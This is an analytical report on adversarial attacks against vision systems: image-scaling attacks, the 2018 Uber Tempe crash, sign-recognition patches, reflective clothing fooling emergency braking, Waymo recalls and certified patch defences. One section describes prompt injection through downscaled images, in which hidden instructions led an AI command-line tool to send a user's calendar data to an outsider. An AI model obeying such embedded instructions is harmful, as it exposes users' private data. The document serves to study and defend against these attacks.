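Defences for the networks themselves have a much worse record. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the network's gradients hard to follow. The researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, in some cases by replacing an awkward step with a smooth approximation, as others had done with the thresholds in Viola–Jones. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more. They chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so these aren't a fair sample of all defences, but the inventors had already tried to test them against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

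The same people invented the repairs and designed the attacks on them, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the resizing tests either. But the repairs have further support, because anyone can count the pixels an attacker must change. Quiring and colleagues call their result a "rare success" and credit the simple structure of resizing. Nobody can do a similar count for a typical network, although some defences against adversarial patches come with proofs.

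But such an argument covers only the attack it describes. The count for the median filter was correct for hiding an image of a wolf in an image of a sheep, but it didn't apply when the attacker wanted a smaller change. The filter was simple enough for Gao and colleagues to explain exactly where the argument failed and why the random filter did better.

### Hidden instructions in 2025

Many newer AI systems can read text in a picture and act on it. This creates a risk of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material meant only to be read. The security company Trail of Bits combined this with the resizing attack in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). It made pictures that looked harmless at full size but contained readable instructions once the software had shrunk them. The attack worked on the AI product Genspark and on several Google products,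 including the Gemini website, a command-line tool and the assistant on an Android phone. Newer models are less likely to need a fixed picture size, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads.

In the main demonstration, one such picture made the command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an outsider. The tool showed no preview, so the user could not see what the model received. The theft also depended on a setting that let the tool act without asking for confirmation. Google reportedly replied that the risk arises only if users turn off a safeguard. Trail of Bits says the setting came from the default configuration of an add-on that connects the tool to other services.

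Trail of Bits advises against looking for the least vulnerable resizing method, because attacks are not limited to the methods it tested. It recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, showing users the image the model will receive, and requiring confirmation before sensitive actions. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence against area resizing, because the company's published tool attacks only the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic methods.

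Two later studies describe related attacks. In one of them, *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) adjusted pictures step by step in response to the model's answers, and report that this manipulated Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87% to 91% of trials. The study is hard to rely on because it used only 20 pictures and its figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5% instead, and the study reports fewer queries per attack than rounds of adjustment, although each round needs at least one query.

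Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) report the more important result in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They used an image generator to work text into textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. A model describing the picture usually did not mention the text at 512 by 512 pixels, but often did once the picture was shrunk to 64 by 64. Averaged over four commercial models, the text was missing from the description at the larger size and present at the smaller size 59% of the time.

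The established repairs hardly affected this attack. In a separate test on an open model, it succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with either area resizing or a median filter. The text is presumably in the broad pattern of light and dark, which averaging preserves, rather than in a few exposed pixels. A person can get a similar effect by stepping back from a picture. The small picture is a fair summary of the large one, so the library code isn't making a mistake. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that people would miss the text at full size.

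The attack succeeds less often when the picture is shrunk less. Its success rate fell to 18% at 128 by 128 pixels and to 7% at 224 by 224, the size many networks use. When AI agents came across the pictures on web pages, about 4% took a relevant harmful action, compared with about 2% for pictures made by a simpler method. Zhao and colleagues' own defence compares what a model reads in the full-size picture with what it reads in nine smaller copies, and rejects the picture if text appears only in the small ones. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 24%, and from 43% to 15% after the attackers had one round to adapt. It rejected none of 110 harmless pictures, but the model has to read every picture ten times.

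### Repairable and repaired

A developer can fix the original fault by changing one setting, whereas fixing FlowNetC required training a new network. But a fix protects only the products whose makers have installed it. When Xiao and colleagues reported the problem in 2019, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and said they were fixing it, and Microsoft was discussing solutions. Gao and colleagues later attacked a Tencent image-analysis service with 3,000 queries per picture. Exploiting the resizing step raised their success rate from 21.8% to 51.7%, so that step was still vulnerable, although this may not have been the service that Xiao and colleagues reported. The attack worked on the Google products in 2025, five years after Quiring and colleagues published their fixes with free code.

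Trail of Bits doesn't say whether any of the affected companies changed its resizing method afterwards. Zhao and colleagues themselves shrank the pictures before giving them to the models, so their results don't show what the companies' own software does.

The delay may be partly because nobody is clearly responsible for the repair. Library maintainers can reasonably say that their library already offers safer methods. Changing the default would slow resizing and slightly change the input to every network that relies on it. The people who build products may not know they have a choice. Xiao and colleagues found that sample programs from the major frameworks resized pictures without the programmer asking for it.

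Outsiders can still test a finished product to find out which resizing method it uses. Trail of Bits sent each system pictures of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, and could usually identify the method from the distortions in the results. A company that buys a vision system could run the same test before relying on the system and again after every software update.

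## Driver assistance: hand-written rules around learned detectors

In a car, most of the hand-written code runs after the network, unlike the resizing code that attackers exploit, which runs before it. A learned detector may report a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, but hand-written rules often determine how long the software relies on that report, where it predicts the person will go, and whether the car brakes.

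Many of these rules can be stated in one sentence, so their failures should be easier to foresee than a detector's. A fatal crash in 2018 is an unusually good test of that idea because the car recorded what each part of its software was doing.

### From detection to braking

A modular driving system passes information through several layers. Detection finds objects in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labels each one, for example as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Tracking links detections over time, so that the software treats successive detections of a person as the same person. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. The last layer plans the car's path and determines whether to brake.

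Detection is now mostly learned, because nobody has written a reliable formula for what a pedestrian looks like. The other layers of the systems described here contain many hand-written rules, but carmakers rarely publish them.

A mistake in one layer can become more dangerous in the next. Suppose a tracker records that a person has moved 0.7 metres towards the car's lane in half a second. That is a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, so if the lane is 3 metres away, the person will reach it in about two seconds. If the software discards the earlier position, it can't calculate a speed from the one that remains, and its prediction of where the person is going is a guess.

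### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and experimental driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

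| Seconds before impact, from NTSB's timeline | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
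| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was travelling at 44 mph when its sensors first detected the woman, about 107 metres away. She was walking across its path from left to right, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would keep walking.

One reason was a rule that made the software stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's label changed. The woman's label changed repeatedly, so the software kept treating her as a new object. By the last change, it had been receiving data about her for four seconds but could use almost none of it to predict her path.

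The software filled the gap with assumptions about what each kind of object usually does. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. It had no built-in assumption that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from the person's movement, and only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

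At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. Avoiding the woman now required harder braking than the software allowed, and for such emergencies Uber had written a rule that suppressed braking for one second. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. Uber said it added the rule because it worried false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. But the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began.

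After the pause, another rule allowed the software to use its maximum permitted braking only if that could prevent a collision, not just make it less severe. Here it could not, so the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a video on a phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

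The car would probably have hit the woman even without the one-second pause. It was about 22 metres from her when the pause began, and the software limited how quickly braking could increase, to an extra 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, which was more time than remained. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking at once within these limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of increase from 5 to 20. With that change and no pause, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s mph. The software would have had to predict her path earlier to avoid her altogether.

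### The label and the rules

The wrong labels were probably a learned error. NTSB says that such systems rely on machine learning but doesn't describe how Uber's classifier worked. It gives two explanations for the labels. Identifying objects is difficult for any driving system, and the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The second explanation would mean that a written rule also affected the labels.

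The changing labels need not have led to a crash. A car should avoid hitting vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects as well as pedestrians, and the woman's successive positions showed that she was approaching the car's lane, however the software classified her. But the rules kept the software from predicting her path when it was uncertain what she was.

Any designer could have expected the classifier to change its answer sometimes and checked how the tracking rule would respond, even though the exact sequence of labels was hard to predict. The need to allow for people crossing mid-road was even easier to foresee. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing that way. The company also used moving dummies to train operators for it. The NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety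 risk" of the software's limits.

Uber could repair the rules directly. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere. Uber also removed the pause and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reactivated Volvo's emergency braking, which it had switched off during tests. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system prevented it in 17 of 20 variations. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it limited the tests to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

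Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to avoid her. This is good evidence that the new software would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show how much the new rules contributed. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the software included other changes, and the label was now correct. Running the new rules with the old, changing labels would have tested the rules better, but NTSB doesn't report such a test.

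### Cars that remember road signs

Uber's software discarded earlier positions too readily. Some commercial cars instead store a road sign's type and location until they have passed it, which affects what an attacker can do with an adversarial patch.

Researchers had already shown that such attacks could work outside the laboratory. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader, and calls this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. But success against one car is weak evidence that the attack would work on others.

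Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both. The researchers agreed with the makers not to reveal which result belongs to which car.

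The researchers chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that keep software from detecting a sign. They could not access the cars' own software, so they computed each attack against two academic detectors and tested whether it transferred to the cars. They printed the patterns, stuck them to stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove each car past three times on the roof of a parking garage. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

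Two of the 30 combinations of attack, academic detector, car and sign worked every time, and the rest never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the papers that introduced the methods. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the car that could read both kinds of sign. One used RP2, which had an average success rate of only 18.9% against academic detectors, so a commercial product can be much more vulnerable than academic results suggest.

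In a separate experiment, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and took the sign away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a full minute, and cleared it only when they passed that place. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

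An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants the car to report a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. If a car has m separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack works with probability p each time, the chances of success are

hiding a sign: pᵐ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If an attack works half the time and has five chances, it has about a 3% chance of working all five times and about a 97% chance of working at least once. Researchers had usually averaged an attack's success over different distances, which would give 50% whether the attack had to work every time or only once.

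Wang and colleagues used a version of this calculation to reassess the three hiding attacks. They measured how often the printed patterns fooled academic detectors at distances up to 30 metres, then estimated what would happen if a car with a sign memory used those detectors.

| Hiding attack, in Wang and colleagues' study | Direct: average success | Direct: estimate with memory | Transferred: average success | Transferred: estimate with memory |
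|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The SIB method can also create false signs. When memory was included, its estimated success rate for creating one was 87.6% for direct attacks and 64.2% for transferred attacks, far above its rates for hiding a sign. Hiding had looked more effective than creating when memory was left out.

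These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of memory, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one distance is independent of success at another. In practice, a pattern that suits the light and the detector may work at nearly every distance, while a poor one fails at all of them. In the tests on real cars, each combination worked either in all three runs or in none, which is consistent with this.

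Memory also can't fully explain why so few attacks worked on the cars. The car without a lasting memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the only car that was fooled had a lasting memory. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one potential major factor. Another may be that the cars' detectors differ from the academic ones, so the patterns transfer badly.

The test speed also made it harder to hide a sign. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph, the limit in the garage, so they took about 22 seconds to reach it. At 30 mph they would have taken less than four seconds and had fewer chances to detect it. The low success rate therefore doesn't reliably predict what would happen on a road.

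Keeping a stop sign in memory until the car reaches it is a sensible rule, since a lorry may block the view. Anyone who knows the rule can easily work out that it will also preserve a false detection. A designer could require several detections before storing a sign, but this would make real signs easier to hide as well as making false ones harder to create. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers about their findings but don't report any repairs.

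### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

Road workers wear reflective strips so that drivers will notice them at night. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, found that some automatic braking systems did not respond to a dummy wearing the strips (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025).

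Its researchers drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. They dressed the dummy in black, in white, in black with a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. They also varied the lighting at the crossing from none to 20 lux, the level federal guidance recommends. The table shows how much the Honda and Mazda slowed with their low-beam headlights on. A figure of 0% means the car hit the dummy without slowing.

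| Car and road lighting, in IIHS's test | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) report that the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. The Subaru failed to stop in time in only one run, with reflective strips and 10 lux of light, and it still slowed by more than 80%.

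The strips had the clearest effect, since neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them at all. The other results are harder to explain because they don't fit a simple rule that brighter clothing or more light helps. The Honda did better with white clothing at 10 lux than at 20, and the Mazda slowed slightly less for white clothing as the light increased.

IIHS says the cause isn't clear. Kidd suggested that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors", and the article suggests that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection software "too brittle". The strips reflect headlight beams back towards the car, so they may have overexposed part of the camera's picture. A learned detector may have been trained on too few pictures of people who appear mainly as bright, separate lines. Or a hand-written rule may discard strong reflections to prevent false alarms from signs and roadside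 posts. Nobody outside the companies, without access to the systems, can tell which explanation is right, or even whether the error came from a learned detector or a hand-written rule.

The sensors might explain why the Subaru Forester did better. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, an account of earlier night tests, IIHS describes systems with one camera, two cameras, a camera and radar, or radar alone. Subaru's system uses two cameras, which can measure distance by comparing their views, while Honda and Mazda combine a camera with radar. But the three companies' software differs too, so a test of three cars can't separate the effects of sensors and software. Kidd told Streetsblog USA in *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) that the Forester's results showed "it can be done".

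A later test suggests that reflective clothing isn't a problem for every car. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*, AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested each car at night, five times with ordinary clothing and five times with the fluorescent and reflective clothing that many road workers wear.

| Car in AAA's night test | Avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing | Avoided it in high-visibility clothing |
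|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to conclude much from a difference between two successes and none. But the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five night runs with the high-visibility outfit, though it avoided the dummy in the same outfit every time in daylight, so the fluorescent colour alone was probably not the problem. The headlight reflections are a likelier cause, especially since another Honda failed in the IIHS test.

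The designers could have found the problem by testing the system with the clothing, without knowing how the detector worked. IIHS's standard test had used a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers, and its night-time ratings gave the CR-V the second-highest grade. A company that designed its system to do well in that test had little reason to try other clothing. Mazda told Streetsblog USA that its engineers were already using the new results, and Honda said it would analyse them, but neither company announced a repair.

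### Recalls as repairs

In the United States, a car recall can now consist of a software update, with no visit to a garage. This makes repairs easier to distribute, but the carmaker still has to find the fault and check that the update fixed it.

Waymo recalled almost 4,000 of its driverless taxis in June 2026. Their software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that some had driven past ramp-closure signs.

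A similar fault led to another recall in November. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports 11 cases of taxis entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix, so it kept the cars off freeways. California had barred them from its freeways a few days before the recall, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The state said three cars had separately driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

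Keeping the cars off freeways makes them less useful, but it works whichever layer failed. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the detector missed the cones and signs, or detected them and later software misjudged which lane they closed.

Waymo issued a second recall at the same time because its cars did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). According to one report, Waymo had already installed an update for this fault.

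Waymo's experience with school buses shows why installing an update isn't enough. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, but some Waymo cars had driven past. Waymo updated the software and recalled 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into that repair. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator said most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the new software was fully in place.

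The update did not eliminate the fault, but it may have reduced it. Nearly a year had passed since the update, so even a lower error rate could have produced more incidents than there were before it. To measure the effect, the regulator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update.

### Driving with one network

Some developers are replacing the separate layers with an end-to-end network, trained largely on recorded driving, that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. NVIDIA's sample network, an early example, turns camera pictures into steering commands, and its small input size could expose it to the resizing attack. Tesla said in early 2024 that a single network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in its software for driving on city streets.

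An end-to-end network needs no written rule for what to do when a label changes, so it can't fail in exactly the way Uber's software did. It might still learn an equivalent flaw, such as giving too little weight to a person's earlier movement, and nobody could find that flaw by reading the code. Such networks can also be attacked, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on these attacks.

End-to-end networks may also make crashes harder to investigate. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software recorded a label and a predicted path for the woman at each moment. Developers can make an end-to-end network produce similar records, but its command to brake may not depend on them. Repairs would also be less certain. Uber could remove the one-second pause from its code and know that it was gone. To correct a learned tendency to delay braking, a developer would have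 to change the training, then test the car in many situations to see how often the fault remained.

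## Neural networks built from interpretable parts

End-to-end networks are hard to inspect and repair because nobody wrote their rules. Several research groups have tried to avoid this problem by building networks that learn from data but reach their answers through steps a person can follow.

Part of a network can seem trustworthy because it has a human name, such as "wing" or "bone spur", or because it has bounded influence, meaning that someone can calculate the most that tampering with it could change the answer. People often confuse these properties, but a part can have either without the other, and only bounded influence supports a proof.

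### Evidence from small regions

Before deep learning, many of the best classifiers recorded which small features an image contained and ignored where they were. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network called BagNet that works in nearly the same way. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so that each final feature depends on a region of the image only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. For each region, the network computes 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for every class. BagNet then averages each class's scores over the whole image and picks the class with the highest average.

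On ImageNet, BagNet's five best guesses included the correct label 87.6% of the time with regions 33 pixels wide and 80.5% of the time with regions 17 pixels wide. The lower figure is about the same as AlexNet's, whose 2012 result was the turning point. Older classifiers had reached 75% at best.

BagNet's last steps only add and average, so anyone can trace an answer back to the image regions that produced it. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet often recognised the tench, a fish, by human fingers, because anglers in the photographs were holding the fish. It labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the picture included pieces of cucumber with apple-like edges. Some errors are predictable without testing any photographs. Five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence of a bicycle than an actual bicycle, because BagNet adds up the wheels and ignores whether a frame connects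 them.

However, only the step that adds up the regions' scores is legible. A deep network still turns the pixels in each region into scores in a way nobody can easily describe. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this by defining interpretability as how evidence from small regions is combined. They suggested using BagNets in autonomous cars to make failures easier to understand, which is a weaker claim than saying failures would be rarer.

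Averaging the regions' scores also gives BagNet little protection against an adversarial patch. If every region's score for the right class is about 1, a single region with a score of 1,000 for a wrong class can outweigh hundreds of others.

### Counting the votes a patch can change

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) used BagNet to build a provable defence against adversarial patches. They first showed that a patch covering 3% of the picture made an ordinary network, ResNet-50, misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet photographs. Each of ResNet-50's final features has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the picture, so a small patch can affect most of them. The patch also produced a few extremely large scores, which dominated the average.

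With small regions, it is possible to count how many a patch can reach. If the patch is p pixels wide, the regions are r pixels wide and neighbouring regions start s pixels apart, the patch touches at most

(p + r − 1) ÷ s

regions in each direction, rounded up. BagNet with 17-pixel regions divides a standard picture into 26 by 26 overlapping regions, or 676, which start 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the picture. It touches at most (32 + 17 − 1) ÷ 8 = 6 regions in each direction, or 36 in all.

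If each region casts one vote, as in an earlier defence that Xiang and colleagues describe, the patch can at worst move 36 votes from the right answer to the runner-up.

| Invented example with 676 votes | Stop sign | Speed limit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 400 | 200 | 76 |
| Worst possible patch | 364 | 236 | 76 |

The stop sign wins whatever the attacker prints, so the answer is provably correct. The proof holds whenever the lead is more than 72 votes, twice the 36 a patch can change. If the vote had been 350 to 290, the worst patch could have made it 314 to 326, and there would be no proof. An actual attack might still fail, since the attacker would have to find a pattern that changes all 36 votes.

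PatchGuard keeps the strength of each region's score, which a plain vote discards. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the 6-by-6 block of regions with the highest total and deletes that block. Suppose a wrong class has a total of 50 outside the patch, and the attacker raises its total inside the patch to 1,000. Because the deleted block has the highest total, it must contain at least 1,000, so at most 50 remains. The right class can lose both its evidence under the patch and its own highest remaining block. If it would still win wherever the patch is placed, the answer is provably correct.

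Xiang and colleagues tested this on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on ImageNette, a set of ten of them.

| PatchGuard with BagNet, in Xiang and colleagues' test | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy without an attack | 55.1% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, provably correct | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| ImageNette, accuracy without an attack | 95.2% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
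| ImageNette, provably correct | 89.0% | 86.7% | 83.0% |

An undefended ResNet correctly classified 76.1% of ImageNet images and 99.6% of ImageNette images. Most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet came from using small regions, since BagNet scored 56.5% even without the defence.

Small receptive fields protected BagNet but made FlowNetC vulnerable, because FlowNetC's later layers spread the errors. In PatchGuard, the only step after the small receptive fields is a sum that limits the damage. A small receptive field therefore helps only if every later step also limits the influence of errors.

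The proof covers one square patch of a known maximum size. It does not cover faint noise over the whole picture, because the noise reaches all 676 regions and no lead is large enough to withstand changes in all of them.

### Proofs for ordinary networks

A later defence, PatchCleanser, gives the same kind of guarantee without small receptive fields. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested it on German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. The defence blanks out part of the picture with a square mask and runs the classifier, once for each of 36 mask positions in a six-by-six grid. The masks overlap so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

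If all 36 answers agree, the software accepts that answer. If they don't, it takes each picture that produced a minority answer and adds every possible second mask, one at a time. It accepts a minority answer only if that answer never changes. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

If the classifier labels the unaltered picture correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks, a total of 666 combinations, then no patch can change the final answer. One mask covers the patch, so the classifier gives the right answer under it, and adding any second mask doesn't change that answer. A wrong dissenting answer is rejected because it changes when a second mask covers the patch.

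| ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser, in Saxena and colleagues' test | Normal training | Training on masked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack, defence off | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy without an attack, defence on | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy on pictures with adversarial patches, defence on | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Provably correct | 4.8% | 60.0% |

With normal training, the defence proved almost nothing, because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits. With a smaller network, it gave no proof for any of the 651 speed-limit signs. Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on pictures with two masks, mostly near the centre. This pushes a network to use whatever remains visible. Some of those cues may come from the background or the photography rather than the sign, and so might not help on other roads.

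Their attack targeted the classifier without the defence, so an attack designed to defeat both could do more damage than the third row shows. Against the worst possible patches, accuracy on these pictures would be between 60.0% and 85.7%. On ordinary signs, the defended network has an error rate of 6.3%, nearly eight times the 0.8% of the normally trained, undefended network. Cars encounter ordinary signs far more often than adversarial ones, so this increase in errors would be hard to accept.

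Other researchers get better figures by proving something weaker. Certified detection guarantees that a patch can't change the answer without setting off an alarm. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), one such method had a provable accuracy only 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy on three image datasets, with patches covering about 2% of each image. The car would still need a safe response to the alarm. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) proves only that the right label stays among the top few guesses. It does so for 29.9% to 57.3% of samples, even with patches 96 pixels wide, but a car may not brake if the right label is only its third guess.

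Patches in these tests are usually small. *CertMask* (2025), for example, uses squares covering 1% to 3% of each ImageNet picture. Such guarantees assume a single patch, so they probably don't cover the pairs of cheek patches that hid faces from phones.

### Networks that find named parts

PatchCleanser bounds the influence of a patch without making anything inside the network legible. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) instead built a classifier with a legible intermediate step. One network marks which pixels belong to each part of an object, such as a turtle's head or a bird's wing, and a tiny second network identifies the object from this map. They trained both networks together on pictures in which people had outlined the parts.

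This resembles the part-based HOG detector, except that people chose and named the parts. On three sets of pictures, the part-based networks were more accurate and more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. On one set, Sitawarin and colleagues found that the part-based networks were more than 10 percentage points more accurate under attack than a ResNet-50 with the same accuracy on unaltered pictures. This is the best evidence in this report that a network built from named parts can also be robust.

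It doesn't show that the names caused the robustness, because an outline of every part also gives the network much more information than a single label for the whole picture. *Feature Averaging* (2024), a study of why ordinary training produces fragile networks, found in theory and experiments that more detailed labels can themselves improve robustness. Training an ordinary network on the same outlines, without making it base its answer on them, would help separate the two explanations.

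A related network called ROCK also finds an object's parts first, then uses them to identify the object. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) warns that one of ROCK's steps has no usable gradient, so tests may have overestimated its robustness. Attackers have broken many defences with such a step. The paper also criticises two-stage networks for needing many extra parameters.

### Attacks on named concepts

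Concept bottleneck networks, which Koh and colleagues generalised in 2020, also compute named intermediate values. They first estimate concepts chosen by people, such as a bird's wing colour or the size of a bone spur, then choose a label using only those estimates. A doctor can read the estimates and correct any that look wrong.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022), Sinha, Huai and colleagues altered pictures to change the concepts a network predicted without changing its final label. This is possible because different concept scores can produce the same label. Suppose a network grades a knee by averaging its scores for bone spurs and joint narrowing. Scores of 1 and 3 give a grade of 2, and so do scores of 3 and 1, but a doctor might treat the two patients differently.

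One study tested networks that used 112 concepts to identify 200 kinds of bird, and networks that used ten concepts to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. A program altered the images, keeping the change to each pixel within a set limit, and tried to erase each bird concept that the network had marked as present, or to change each knee score by more than 2 units.

| Training method in Sinha and colleagues' test | Bird concepts erased | Knee concepts changed |
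|---|---|---|
| Both stages together | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts first, then labels | 56% | 54% |
| With adversarial training on the concepts | 23% | 1% |

A second attack made the network list false concepts for the birds, about 30% as many as it had originally listed, while keeping over 90% of the originals. A third attack both added and erased concepts, and the lists before and after shared only 20% to 25% of their combined entries. Adversarial training helped against all three attacks. The drop to 1% is so steep that other researchers should test the network with different attacks before anyone relies on it.

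An attack can also change the label while the list of concepts looks the same, because concept scores are not yes-or-no answers. Suppose the second stage is a linear classifier whose weights are about 1 in size, and the attacker moves each of the 112 scores by 0.05 in the most harmful direction. The total shifts by about 5.6, which could easily change the label. Yet a concept that falls from 0.90 to 0.85 still counts as present, so a person reading the list could see no difference. Small changes add up in the same way in attacks on linear classifiers that use pixels, but here the attacker still has to find pixel changes that move the concept scores as needed.

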